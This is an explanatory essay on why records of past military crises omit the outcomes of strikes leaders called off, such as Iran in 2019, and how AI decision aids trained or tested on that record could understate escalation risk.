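# Human restraint in past military crises and the limits of the record as a guide for AI decision aids

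## What does the record of past crises leave out, and which AI systems might learn from it?

Restraint in a military crisis means deciding against a forceful option that is open at the time. Presidents, ministers and officers have shown restraint in many confrontations between states, some of them nuclear. Scholars, officials and journalists have produced a large crisis record, meaning all the datasets, archives, histories and strategic writing about past crises that a person or computer system can learn from. When a leader rejects an option, nobody sees what it would have led to, so that outcome is missing from the record. This gap matters more now that armed forces use artificial intelligence to assess battlefields and suggest actions. A system that learns from the record, or whose makers check it against the record, may underestimate the risk of escalation, meaning a rise in a conflict's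 intensity or scope, up to and including nuclear use.

### The strike on Iran that did not happen

In June 2019 Iran shot down an American RQ-4 Global Hawk surveillance drone near the Strait of Hormuz. Iran said the drone had entered its airspace. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, said that was false and that the drone was in international airspace, according to the United States Institute of Peace. President Donald Trump's senior military advisers settled on a plan to strike three sites inside Iran.

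Lemire, Mascaro and Riechmann (2019), in *How Many People Will Be Killed?*, reconstructed President Trump's decision to call off a strike from the accounts of more than a dozen legislators, aides and officials. The national security adviser, John Bolton, had been pressing for the strike. Senator Chuck Schumer told Trump that such conflicts tend to escalate and that he could "bumble" into a war he did not intend. The television host Tucker Carlson was arguing against war privately and on air. By Trump's own account, he asked shortly before the launch how many people would die, was told 150, judged that out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft, and stopped the operation.

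Parts of that account are uncertain. According to officials in a Washington Post report excerpted by Small Wars Journal, Trump had already received the estimate of up to 150 casualties earlier the same day. If so, the number alone cannot explain why he changed course in the evening. Trump also said that he had not given final approval and that no planes were in the air, but earlier reports differed, as DW (2019) noted in *Trump called off Iran strikes over potential death toll*. The United States also launched a cyberattack that day, with Trump's approval, on Iranian computers that controlled rocket and missile launchers, according to officials quoted by the Los Angeles Times (2019) in *U.S. struck Iranian military computers after downing of drone*. The record for June 2019 therefore shows the United States replacing a military strike with a cyberattack, for reasons that remain in some doubt.

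The record does not show what the air strikes would have led to. Iran might have absorbed them, or it might have fired on American bases or on shipping, and Washington might then have responded with a larger attack than the one planned on three sites. An analyst can argue for any of these, but each is a counterfactual outcome, meaning what would have happened if the president had chosen differently.

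The war that the United States began against Iran on 28 February 2026 provides little evidence of how Tehran would have interpreted a single limited strike in 2019. The 2026 campaign hit more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, and it came nearly seven years after the drone incident, when conditions were different. Alhurra reported in *Seventy-Eight Hours to Stand Down* (2026) that Trump also called off another planned air campaign against Iran that year, after three days of preparation, so its result was never observed either.

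### Unseen outcomes, unrecorded episodes and thin writing on restraint

The Iran case is an example of an unseen outcome. The episode is famous and reporters covered it within hours, but we still don't know what an American strike would have led to. More archival work would help only indirectly. Iranian war plans from 2019, if they ever became public, might show how Iran's commanders intended to respond to a strike. That would be valuable evidence about the likely result, but people under fire do not always follow their plans.

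A separate problem is that some tense periods pass quietly and never enter the data, so even the decision to hold back is lost. Iakhnis and James (2019), in *Near crises in world politics*, pointed out that the best-known dataset of international crises contains only episodes that had already escalated to the level of a crisis. Anyone who studies escalation with those cases alone misses the episodes that stopped short of a crisis and risks selection bias, a distortion that comes from how cases enter the sample.

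To reduce this gap in the record, Iakhnis and James collected near crises, in which a government perceives a threat to its basic values and has limited time to respond but does not yet see a heightened chance of fighting. They found 86 between December 1918 and the end of 2015 that never grew into full crises. These include the Soviet downing of an American U-2 spy plane in 1960, the shooting down of a Korean airliner in 1983 and the American downing of Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988.

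To build the dataset, two researchers searched each month's news for candidates, and the team then checked the promising ones against academic sources. An episode that stayed inside a foreign ministry or command post and never reached the newspapers had little chance of being included. About half the candidates were dropped at the news stage, and roughly a quarter of the rest entered the dataset. Iakhnis and James interpret the small total as a sign that their definition isolates knife-edge events. The total may also be small because little of this kind of tension reaches print. Both explanations could be true, and the total alone is not enough to distinguish between them.

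The remaining gap is that the record covers conflict more fully than calm. Threats, mobilisations and battles generate news, memoirs and doctrine, while an uneventful week generates little, and a system that learns from text takes in that imbalance. How large the imbalance is, and how much it affects a model's behaviour, are open questions, and the Iran case offers evidence on both sides. Journalists wrote a great deal about Trump's decision to stop, so restraint does get recorded when it is dramatic. But *Under the Nuclear Shadow*, a study of surveillance technology in nuclear crises by Hersman, Younis and colleagues, cites the same episode to illustrate how aerial spying can provoke escalation, with the president's reversal as the last step. One citation can't establish a pattern across the literature, but it does show how strategic writing can present a case of restraint as a case about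 danger.

To narrow some of these gaps, researchers can search for more quiet episodes, and developers can add more writing about de-escalation to a model's training data. Neither would show what the 2019 strike would have caused.

### What the two main datasets contain

Quantitative research on crises between states relies heavily on two collections. The International Crisis Behavior project (ICB), founded in 1975, defines its cases by what leaders perceived. A state is in a foreign policy crisis when its highest leaders see a threat to one or more basic values, a finite time to respond, and a heightened probability of military hostilities. An international crisis combines the foreign policy crises of all the states in the same confrontation. It begins when the first state perceives all three conditions and ends when the last state no longer does. The Cuban Missile Crisis, for example, is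 one international crisis made up of Soviet, American and Cuban foreign policy crises.

The International Crisis Behavior Project's *Version 16* covers 1918 to 2021 and contains 512 international crises and 1,131 crisis actors, where each actor is one state in one crisis. According to the project's guide, *Welcome to the ICB Data Viewer*, coders fill in more than 200 variables across the crisis and actor files, and the project also publishes a narrative summary of each crisis. The variables include what triggered the crisis, how each state responded, whether great powers or international organisations became involved, and how the crisis ended.

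The Militarized Interstate Disputes (MID) data define cases by states' actions instead of their perceptions. A case exists when one state explicitly threatens, displays or uses military force against another state's government, forces, property or territory. The current edition, the Correlates of War Project's *Militarized Interstate Disputes (v5.0)*, covers 1816 to 2014. One file has a record for each dispute and another has a record for each participant. From 1993 onwards, the data also break disputes down into single incidents. The hostility scale runs from no militarised action up to war, with use of force at level 4 and war at level 5. Several uses of force can add up to a war even if no single incident reaches level 5.

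The June 2019 episode shows what each dataset would leave out. MID ends five years too early to include it, but under MID's rules Iran's shooting down of the drone would presumably count as a use of force. The air strike that the president planned and cancelled would not, and it could enter the data only through a public threat or a visible movement of forces. ICB covers 2019, and its narrative summaries have room for options that leaders considered and dropped. If the episode met the project's three conditions, coders could record that Washington saw a crisis and how it responded. Neither dataset could record the consequences of bombing the three sites, because the strike never happened.

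Both projects set out to describe what states perceived and did, and both publish their rules, so the coders are not at fault. The problem arises when someone treats a table of the actions states took as a table of all the actions they could have taken.

### What a decision aid does with history

A decision aid is software that assesses a situation, forecasts what may happen or proposes options to a military or political decision-maker. The same product can do all three, but each job draws on the past differently. Assessment means working out what is going on now, such as whether the trucks in a satellite image are missile launchers. Forecasting means predicting what the other side will do next. A useful forecast is usually conditional, since a commander wants to know what will follow if a strike goes ahead and if it does not. A proposal ranks actions, so it contains a forecast for each one,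 even if the software never displays it.

Unseen outcomes therefore do little harm to the reading of an image but could do a lot to a conditional forecast. In a policy brief on AI and escalation, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) similarly recommends using AI for narrow questions that suit it and leaving problems such as interpreting an adversary's intent to human judgement.

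Developers can use the crisis record to train or test a decision aid. In training, they adjust the system's internal parameters until its outputs fit a set of examples. In testing, they leave the parameters unchanged and compare the outputs with cases whose course they know. Such a test on past events is called a back-test.

If the June 2019 crisis were a training example, it would pair a situation (a drone lost, no American dead) with a choice (a cyberattack instead of an air strike). A system could learn a decision rule, the pattern that links situations to choices, from many such pairs and so imitate past leaders. It could not learn from this pair how Iran responds to air strikes. A back-test could show whether a system's advice on bombing matched Trump's decision, but not whether that advice was better than the alternative. The missing results of strikes not carried out can bias a forecast,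 and the size and direction of that bias depend largely on why leaders held back.

The distinction matters for language models. These are AI systems trained on large amounts of text to produce text, and usually trained further on human or automated feedback. A model may be tested on material drawn from ICB's tables even if the tables were never in its training data. Its training data may also have included thousands of pages about the Cuban Missile Crisis before anyone thought of using the model for military advice.

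### What armed forces were using in 2026

The best-documented system is the Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir builds for the Pentagon. It grew out of Project Maven, a 2017 initiative that used computer vision to sort through drone footage. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, Maven gathers intelligence from many sources on one map. The Central Command version drew on 179 sources in 2024. Computer-vision models mark possible targets, and a recommendation algorithm then proposes and ranks the aircraft or weapons that could strike them. The user can order the strike from the same screen. CSIS estimates that Maven has roughly 80,000 users, extrapolating from a reported 20,000 in May 2025 and Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months.

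Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, was added to Maven in late 2024. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that Central Command used Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war against Iran. According to Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026), the combined system sorts targets by type, ranks them by strategic importance, and draws up new lists within minutes of processing damage reports. The Pentagon is reportedly also using AI to assess whether strikes are legal, according to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York.

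Claude is one component of a much bigger targeting system, as Defense One stressed in *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026), and it is not always clear from these reports which component did what. Their sourcing is also uneven. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, has publicly described Maven's functions, but the Washington Post's account of the opening strikes, which appears in The News International's *Anthropic's AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran*, relied on three unnamed people familiar with the system.

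Most of this work is targeting, which begins after a president has decided to fight, and none of these accounts describes Maven advising on whether to attack Iran. But the boundary between targeting and that decision is not firm. A ranked list that puts command posts near the top steers commanders towards a riskier kind of target, and American forces hit more than 2,000 command-and-control targets in those 38 days. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, has said that language models can help analysts develop courses of action and interpret an adversary's intent, though CSET would leave interpreting intent to people. Whether human approval is enough of a check at this speed is already disputed in Congress, where witnesses at a September hearing doubted it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can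 authenticate, critics warn*).

Conclusions about any single model may become outdated quickly, because the models available to the Pentagon have been changing. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon responded by labelling the company a supply-chain risk and requiring its own vendors to remove Claude from their Pentagon work. On 1 May, the department raised the number of AI vendors cleared for its most highly classified networks from one to eight.

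### What is public about the training data

Only the outlines of how Maven was trained are public. CSIS reports that developers often train or fine-tune computer-vision models on specialised datasets for a particular task, while language models learn from much broader material, including web text, books and code. CSIS does not mention ICB or MID in its description of Maven, and public accounts of the Iran campaign do not establish that developers trained any part of the system on either dataset.

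A language model's training data may well include some of this material, since both datasets are free to download and ICB's crisis summaries are on the open web. It may also include far more journalism, memoirs and strategic studies about the same events. This is an inference from availability, and training on such text is a much looser way of learning from history than fitting a forecasting model to 512 coded crises. Users can also supply history after training. One Maven tool lets them upload their own documents for a language model to work on, so a staff officer could upload a case study of 2019.

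Even less is public about testing. The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy requires the department to adopt leading models within 30 days of release, and created a board that can waive testing requirements not set by law. Kane and Chaudhry argue that the department's capacity to evaluate these models has not kept pace with the number it admits. Public accounts of Maven do not show whether anyone has tested it, or the language models inside it, on past crises in which a leader held back.

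## How can a past decision to hold back mislead a model?

A dangerous condition can look safe in the data if people have always treated it with special care. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes an example from medicine. In the mid-1990s, researchers tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. One system learned that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other patients. The pattern was real, but it arose because doctors usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that their death rate fell below the average. Without hospital care their risk would have been much higher, so a hospital that used the pattern to decide admissions would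 have sent home some of the people who most needed treatment.

A forecast of war could go wrong in the same way if leaders held back most often in the crises where force was most dangerous.

### Why the asthma rule was hard to catch

The researchers noticed the rule because one system they were testing produced readable rules. Their neural networks, which are flexible models whose workings are hard to inspect, were more accurate. On one dataset the best network scored 0.86 and logistic regression, a simpler statistical method, scored 0.77, on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is a perfect ranking of patients by risk. The team still chose logistic regression for real patients. They knew several ways to correct the networks for asthma, but they worried that the networks had learned similar patterns that nobody could see. The networks might, for example, have learned that pregnancy lowers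 the risk of death, a pattern that would arise because doctors treat pregnant women more aggressively.

Caruana and colleagues later returned to one of the project's datasets, which covered 14,199 pneumonia patients, of whom 1,542 died. They trained a more readable type of model on 9,847 of these patients, and it again linked asthma to lower risk, along with chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspect that patients with these other two conditions also got earlier or more aggressive care. Yet the model outperformed every alternative on the other 4,352 patients, whose records they had kept out of training. That test could not expose the error, because doctors had treated those patients according to the same habits. A model that attributes the benefits of intensive care to asthma predicts more accurately as long as asthmatics keep going to intensive care.

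In *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites*, Lasko, Strobl and Stead (2024) argue that the model correctly estimated how likely a patient was to survive with the usual hospital care, though later commentators often said it had learned the wrong thing. Its users, they say, wanted to know how likely the patient was to survive at home. The original researchers had openly assumed that the two likelihoods would be similar for low-risk patients, but the assumption failed for asthmatics. If Lasko and colleagues are right, adjusting the weight on asthma by hand, as Caruana and colleagues proposed, corrects one visible error, but the model still estimates survival with hospital care rather than survival at home.

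A forecasting model fitted to past crises estimates how often war follows when leaders behave as they usually have, but it does not estimate what will happen if a president orders a strike.

| Pneumonia study | Military crisis |
|---|---|
| A patient has pneumonia | Two states are in a confrontation |
| The patient has a history of asthma | There is a sign of unusual danger, such as nuclear forces on alert |
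| Doctors choose intensive care | Leaders decline to strike |
| Doctors send the patient home | Leaders order the strike |
| The patient dies | War breaks out |
| The model links asthma to a lower risk of death | The model links nuclear alerts to a lower risk of war |

The comparison is imperfect. Doctors knew from other evidence that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, so the rule immediately looked wrong to them. Strategists have no comparable knowledge about nuclear alerts, and some might accept a model's link between alerts and peace as a sensible finding about deterrence. The hospital data also covered thousands of patients, while the International Crisis Behavior dataset has 512 crises. Finally, intensive care has known benefits, whereas restraint can be dangerous if it encourages an opponent.

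### How leaders' choices enter a forecast of war

The risk of war in a given kind of situation depends on what leaders tend to do there and on what each action leads to:

P(war | situation) = sum over options of P(option | situation) × P(war | option, situation)

The vertical bar means "given". The first factor, P(option | situation), is the leaders' decision rule expressed as probabilities. The second is the risk of each option. A dataset of past crises reflects both factors multiplied together, and a model that predicts war from the situation alone learns only their combined effect.

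The total can hide information. For example, suppose the record contains 200 crises in which leaders could have used a particular forceful option, such as an air strike.

| | Mild crises | Severe crises |
|---|---|---|
| Number of crises | 150 | 50 |
| Times leaders took the forceful option | 60 (40%) | 2 (4%) |
| Wars that followed the forceful option | 3 (5%) | 1 (50%) |
| Wars that followed when leaders declined it | 0 | 0 |
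| Recorded risk of war | 2% | 2% |

Leaders used force in 40% of the mild crises, and it led to war 5% of the time, so the overall risk of war was 2%. In the severe crises, they used force only 4% of the time, but it led to war 50% of the time, so the overall risk was also 2%. A model given only the severity of each crisis would predict the same risk of war for both groups, because leaders' caution in the severe crises offset the tenfold greater danger of using force.

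Now suppose that leaders follow a decision aid's advice and take the forceful option in 25 of the 50 severe crises instead of 2. If force still leads to war half the time, the risk in severe crises becomes 50% × 50%, or 25%. The crises are the same, but the aid has changed how often leaders choose force, so the recorded 2% no longer applies. *The Disconnect Between Development and Intended Use of Clinical Prediction Models*, a review of Covid-19 models, calls this the "prediction paradox". It warns that if a clinician decides on treatment using a risk score that ignored treatment, the new decisions change the treatment policy on which the score depended.

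### What the data can establish without assumptions

The 25% figure depends on the strong assumption that the two severe crises in which leaders used force were typical of all fifty. Leaders may have used force only when they had good reason to think the opponent would back down, in which case force would have gone worse in the other crises. Or they may have used it only when war was coming anyway.

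Without that assumption, the data allow a wide range of answers. Leaders used force in 2 of the 50 severe crises, and one of those became a war. The results of using force in the other 48 are unknown. If leaders had always used force in severe crises, the share that became wars could have been anywhere from 2% (1 in 50, if none of the 48 had become a war) to 98% (49 in 50, if all of them had). In the mild crises, where leaders declined to use force 90 times out of 150, the same reasoning gives a range from 2% to 62%.

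In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) developed bounds of this type to compare human decisions with those of an algorithm acting alone. In a commentary on their work, *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) explains that when the data come from one group of human decision-makers, the width of the bounds is proportional to the share of cases in which the algorithm would act and the people did not. In the severe crises, that share is 48 out of 50, which produces the gap of 96 percentage points. If the aid recommended force in only 25 severe crises, including the 2 where leaders had used it, 23 results would be unknown and the range would run from 2% to 48%.

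More data of the same kind would not narrow the gap. If we had 5,000 severe crises and leaders still used force in 4% of them, the gap would remain 96 points wide, because we would not know what would have happened if leaders had used force in the other 96%.

Even these bounds somewhat understate the uncertainty, because they describe only the 50 crises in the record. A forecast of the next crisis is also uncertain because the sample is so small. If the two uses of force were a random sample, one war in two attempts would give a standard 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 99%. The method also assumes that the choice in one case does not affect the outcome of another. That is plausible for two unrelated loan applicants but doubtful for two crises a year apart between the same governments, since an opponent who saw the first strike will prepare for a second.

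### Selective labels, overlap and private information

Statisticians call the missing results in this example a selective labels problem, because an outcome enters the data only when a human decision allows it to occur. The term comes from *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017), which uses the example of bail. A court learns whether a defendant fails to return for trial only if a judge released that defendant. Crises differ slightly from bail because a war can break out whether leaders hold back or attack, so the record at least contains the result of restraint.

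D’Amour encountered the problem as a graduate student, when he advised a company that wanted to use machine learning to decide on small loans. Repayment records could be used to check the system's decision to refuse a loan that a human officer had approved, but not its decision to approve one that the officer had refused, because that loan was never made. A back-test of a military decision aid would have the same limitation. Testers could check advice to hold back when commanders had attacked, because they would know what the attack led to. They could not check the more dangerous kind of error, which is advice to attack when commanders had held back.

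The gap is less serious when there is overlap, meaning that leaders tried each option at least sometimes in each kind of situation. An analyst can then compare similar crises in which leaders chose differently. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that it is rarely reasonable to expect overlap when experts control which outcomes become visible. The cases that experts find easiest to reject never produce a result. In New Hampshire, for example, people arrested for murder may be ineligible for bail, so a model trained on released defendants has little or no evidence about them. If it has none, it can only extrapolate from other groups.

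No state has ever used a nuclear weapon against another nuclear-armed state, so a model has no such cases to compare with decisions to hold back, and every estimate of the consequences comes from theory, simulation or analogy. Comparisons are generally better for conventional air strikes, which states have both launched and withheld in similar situations, though perhaps not in the most dangerous confrontations.

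Even with good overlap, a model can be misled if leaders acted on information that is missing from the data. D'Amour refers to the unrecorded "intangibles" behind human decisions. A loan officer may notice how an applicant answers a question. A president may know that an intelligence source is unreliable, or may have received a private message that the other side wants a way out. If such information affected both the choice and the likely result, two crises that look identical in the data were actually different. Statisticians call this confounding, and *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) warns that ignoring it produces inaccurate predictions and misleading evaluations of those predictions.

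In the invented example, suppose leaders could tell severe crises from mild ones but nobody recorded the difference. The data would show 200 similar-looking crises, 62 uses of force and 4 wars, and an analyst would conclude that force leads to war about 6.5% of the time. If an aid relied on that number and recommended force in every crisis, war would follow in about 16% of them (5% of the 150 mild crises and 50% of the 50 severe ones). The estimate is too low because leaders had mostly used force in mild crises, where it was less likely to lead to war.

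Archives can reduce this problem. Minutes, intercepts and memoirs sometimes show what a leader knew at the time, and a researcher who adds that information to the data can make fairer comparisons. But if every leader in similar circumstances made the same choice, archives cannot supply the missing cases in which a leader chose differently.

### A model that imitates commanders

Restraint in the record would affect a decision aid differently depending on how developers build it. The simplest design imitates experienced commanders by predicting what they would have done in a given situation and recommending that.

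A model that imitates human decisions avoids the selective labels problem in one respect. The record includes the human choice in every case, whatever the result, so, as De-Arteaga and colleagues point out, developers can train and test such a model by standard methods. If commanders took the forceful option in 4% of severe crises, an accurate imitator would recommend it about as often, or never if it always chose the most common action. It would reproduce the commanders' restraint without needing data on what that restraint had prevented.

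However, a model that imitates commanders reproduces their restraint only if its data record the features that made them hold back. In the version of the example where severity goes unrecorded, leaders used force in 62 of 200 crises, so the model would recommend force in 31% of severe crises and 31% of the others. That matches the overall human rate, but the model would recommend force in about 15 severe crises instead of 2. If leaders followed its advice, the expected number of wars would rise from four to about ten.

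Imitation also becomes less reliable over a long sequence of decisions. Levine and colleagues (2020) explain why in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, a tutorial on learning from fixed datasets. A model that makes an unusual choice moves into a situation its training examples did not cover. It is then more likely to make another mistake, which takes it still further from those examples. If the model errs with probability ε in familiar situations and must make H decisions in a row, the best general guarantee on the expected number of mistakes grows with H² × ε. If experts could also supply the correct choice in the unfamiliar situations the model reaches, the guarantee would improve to H × ε. For ten decisions and a 1% error rate, those terms are 1 mistake and 0.1. These are worst-case limits, not forecasts, but a thirteen-day crisis involves many linked decisions, and nobody can ask Kennedy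 what he would have done in situations he never faced.

A model that imitates commanders will also copy their mistakes. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues, 2021) cautions that experts may agree because they are right or because they share a false belief, and the data alone do not show which. Language models learn mostly from writing about commanders, so experiments with simulated crises are a better guide to how these models behave than the historical record is.

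### A model that predicts outcomes

Another kind of decision aid forecasts what will happen and leaves the choice to its users. This design carries the clearest risk of treating past restraint as a sign that a crisis was safe.

The risk is greatest if the forecast ignores the options altogether. In the example, such a model would assign a 2% risk to both severe and mild crises. Its forecasts would be accurate on past cases, and an officer could reasonably but wrongly conclude that there was room to take a harder line in a severe crisis. Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Ground(less) Truth*, cite research on similar errors in social and medical programmes. When a model ignores an intervention that lowers risk, it systematically underestimates the danger to the high-risk people who would benefit most from the intervention. If restraint works the same way, forecasts will be most misleading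 for the crises in which restraint did the most good.

A better model would take the option as an input and produce one forecast for a strike and another for holding back. This would separate the two factors in the formula, but the forecast for a strike in a severe crisis would still rest on two cases. Many models would also draw on the 60 mild crises in which leaders used force, which would pull the estimate down from 50% towards 5%. That is wise only if severe crises resemble mild ones, and two cases are too few to show whether they do.

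As a remedy, De-Arteaga and colleagues proposed in a 2018 paper to treat experts' consistent decisions as information about the missing outcomes. They worked with 83,311 reports to a child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Where the predicted chance that call workers would investigate was below 5%, the researchers filled in the missing outcome by assuming, as the workers' decisions implied, that the child would not need to be removed from home.

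Leaders in the example used force in 4% of severe crises, just under that threshold. Applied literally, the method would record all 48 refusals as wars that leaders had foreseen and avoided. The estimated risk of force in severe crises would then be 49 in 50, or 98%, which is the upper bound. This overcorrects for any tendency to read restraint as safety, because the method assumes that people decide by predicting the outcome in question. Leaders decline to attack for many other reasons, including law, cost, domestic politics and the number of people who would die in the strike itself. By Trump's account, he stopped the 2019 attack on Iran because 150 deaths seemed disproportionate, which is weak evidence that he expected a war.

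Restraint is informative, but its meaning depends on the reason for it. If a dataset recorded why leaders declined an option, developers could treat a refusal based on fear of escalation differently from one based on a lack of aircraft.

### A model that searches for the best option

The most ambitious design looks for the action with the best expected result, even if no commander ever chose it. The usual method is reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the results and gradually learns which actions earn the most. A chess program can do this by playing millions of games. Governments cannot stage real crises for practice, so a system would have to learn about them through offline reinforcement learning, which uses a fixed record of past situations, actions and results.

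Levine and colleagues describe this as answering "what if" questions. A system meant to outperform the people in its data must at some point do something they did not do. *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* (2024) adds that these questions are especially hard to answer from a fixed dataset when hidden factors influenced the recorded choices. A system that could act and observe the results would not depend in the same way on the reasons behind other people's choices.

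Even without hidden factors, offline methods tend to overvalue untried actions. The system estimates how good each action is and picks the one with the highest estimate. Data correct the estimates for actions that people took often, but not for actions they never took, so some of those estimates will be too high and others too low. These errors may be random, but picking the highest estimate consistently favors actions that are overvalued. Suppose five untried actions are equally good, and each estimate is independently as likely to be too high as too low. The highest estimate will be too high unless all five are too low, so the chance that it is too high is 31 in 32.

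The bias grows over a sequence of decisions because the system calculates the value of an action today partly from the best-looking action available tomorrow. If tomorrow's estimate is inflated, today's will be too, and Rawat (2026) notes in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* that these errors compound across the planning horizon. *SMAC* (2026), a paper on moving systems from fixed data to live use, describes a feedback loop in which overestimates make the system favour bad untried actions, whose inflated values then feed into further estimates. In live use a bad result would eventually break the loop, but a fixed record contains no results for untried actions.

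Because leaders held back in past crises, the actions missing from a decision aid's data will often be the most forceful ones, and the aid may overrate them. If leaders consistently refused to bomb missile sites in nuclear crises, the data contain no disasters that followed such an attack. A system without safeguards against this bias might extrapolate from successful strikes on weaker states and rate the attack highly. The same bias could inflate the value of any untried action, including a concession.

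The main remedy is pessimism, in which developers subtract a penalty from the estimated value of each action, with a larger penalty where there are fewer data. In one version that Rawat describes, the penalty is proportional to 1/√N, where N is the number of times the action appears in that situation. With 60 uses of force in mild crises and 2 in severe ones, the penalty would be about five and a half times as large in severe crises. Other methods forbid actions that are too unlike those in the data, or train the system without ever estimating the value of such actions.

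Rawat compared several methods for pricing perishable stock in a simulated shop over 20 periods. The data came from a sensible pricing rule that charged more when demand was high, with some random variation. An unprotected method earned 24.7% of the best possible return, and three protected methods earned about 92%. Plain imitation of the old pricing rule earned 96.8%. A shop is much simpler than a crisis, and the result depends on the quality of the original rule. Still, it is a warning that a method meant to improve on human decisions can do worse than they did, and that pessimism can recover most of the loss but does not guarantee a gain.

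Pessimism keeps a system close to past behaviour, whether or not that behaviour was peaceful. In severe crises where leaders nearly always held back, the system penalises force. But if commanders in some other situation had always retaliated, it would penalise holding back, because that would be the untested action.

A penalty also cannot supply missing evidence. In the survey *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, Steier (2026) concludes that when past data do not cover the situations and actions a better policy would need, reliable improvement is impossible without further assumptions. Steier advises practitioners with poor coverage to estimate a range of outcomes and not to deploy the new policy until they can collect more data. Collecting real data on the most dangerous options in a nuclear crisis would require someone to take them, which one hopes will never happen.

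### When the bias disappears or reverses

The recorded risk is a fair guide as long as leaders keep behaving as they did. If an aid only estimates how many of next year's crises will end in war, and its forecasts change nobody's decisions, then 2% is the right answer for both groups in the example. The recorded figure would also hold if every option carried the same risk of war, because the first factor in the formula would then make no difference.

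An aid that does change decisions can still produce sound forecasts for each option if two conditions hold. The data must include everything that influenced both the choice and the outcome, and there must be overlap, meaning that each option had some chance of being chosen in every kind of case. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (Liu, Molinari and Velez, 2026) studies the trade-off between an algorithm's accuracy and its fairness when some outcomes are missing. Under these two conditions the data give a single answer for that trade-off, but without restrictions on how people made their choices they generally give a range. Medical researchers can meet the first condition by assigning treatments at random, as *From algorithms to action* explains, although a single trial is often too small to cover many kinds of patient. Governments will not choose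 between peace and bombing at random, so crisis researchers have to argue that their data are complete enough, and critics can always suggest that some secret influence is missing from the data.

If an aid makes leaders more cautious than they used to be, the bias reverses and the record overstates the danger. In the example, leaders who never used force in severe crises would face no wars, assuming restraint remained as safe as before, so the recorded 2% would be too high. The evidence for this case is also much better, because leaders held back in 48 of the 50 severe crises and the results are on record.

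The bias can also reverse, depending on when leaders chose to use force. Suppose again that severity is missing from the data, but that leaders used force mainly in severe crises, perhaps because they saw no alternative. They use force in 20 of the 150 mild crises, with 1 war, and in 40 of the 50 severe ones, with 20 wars. The data show 21 wars after 60 uses of force, a rate of 35%. If leaders used force in every crisis, the rate would be about 16%. The record therefore makes force look more than twice as dangerous as it would be on average, and a model trained on it would err towards caution.

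Past decisions to hold back can also mislead a model. The example assumed that no war followed when leaders held back, but they may have held back mainly when they could tell that the opponent was bluffing or satisfied. An aid that recommended restraint against a determined attacker based on those cases would underestimate the risk of doing nothing. Which of these patterns best describes real crises is an empirical question that scholars of war were studying long before anyone proposed training a model on their data.

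## What have researchers on war learnt about the cases they cannot see?

Political scientists have long argued about how often threats prevent attacks, and part of the argument turned out to depend on cases missing from the record. Paul Huth and Bruce Russett found 58 crises in which one state threatened another and a third state tried to protect the target. They judged that the protector's threat had worked in 34 of them, or almost 60%. Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein re-examined most of the same crises, accepted only 10 as real attempts at deterrence, and counted at most two successes.

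The two pairs agreed on what success meant, so their dispute seemed to be about how to read historical documents. Fearon (2002), in *Selection Effects and Deterrence*, argued that the deeper problem was that neither pair had considered how states get into crises.

### Why a firm threat can look useless

A leader who makes a public threat and then backs down usually loses political support at home. Leaders are therefore wary of threatening a country whose protector seems likely to fight. Opportunists, who want an easy gain and would retreat if they met resistance, mostly leave such a country alone. The states that challenge it anyway tend to be determined ones that have already accepted a serious risk of war. When the protector threatens to fight, they believe the threat but go ahead, because they expected it.

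If the protector seems unlikely to fight, more opportunists will challenge it. The protector may then bluff, since a bluff has a good chance of working against an opportunist. The possibility of a bluff makes its threat less believable, but the threat often succeeds.

An invented example shows how far this can distort the record. Suppose 100 states might challenge a country with a firm pledge of protection, and another 100 might challenge a country with a loose pledge. In each group, 80 are opportunists and 20 are determined. The protector responds to every challenge with a threat. Every opportunist then backs down, and every determined state attacks.

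| | Firm pledge | Loose pledge |
|---|---|---|
| Opportunists that make a challenge | 5 of 80 | 60 of 80 |
| Determined states that make a challenge | 15 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Crises in the record | 20 | 80 |
| Attacks | 15 | 20 |
| Share of crises in which the protector's threat fails | 75% | 25% |
| Share of all potential challengers that attack | 15% | 20% |

The firm pledge prevents 60 crises and five attacks. Yet a researcher with data only on crises would see threats fail three times as often under the firm pledge as under the loose one. In Fearon's terms, the pledge strengthens general deterrence, which keeps states from making a challenge. The record of crises shows only immediate deterrence, the attempt to stop an attack after a state has made a challenge.

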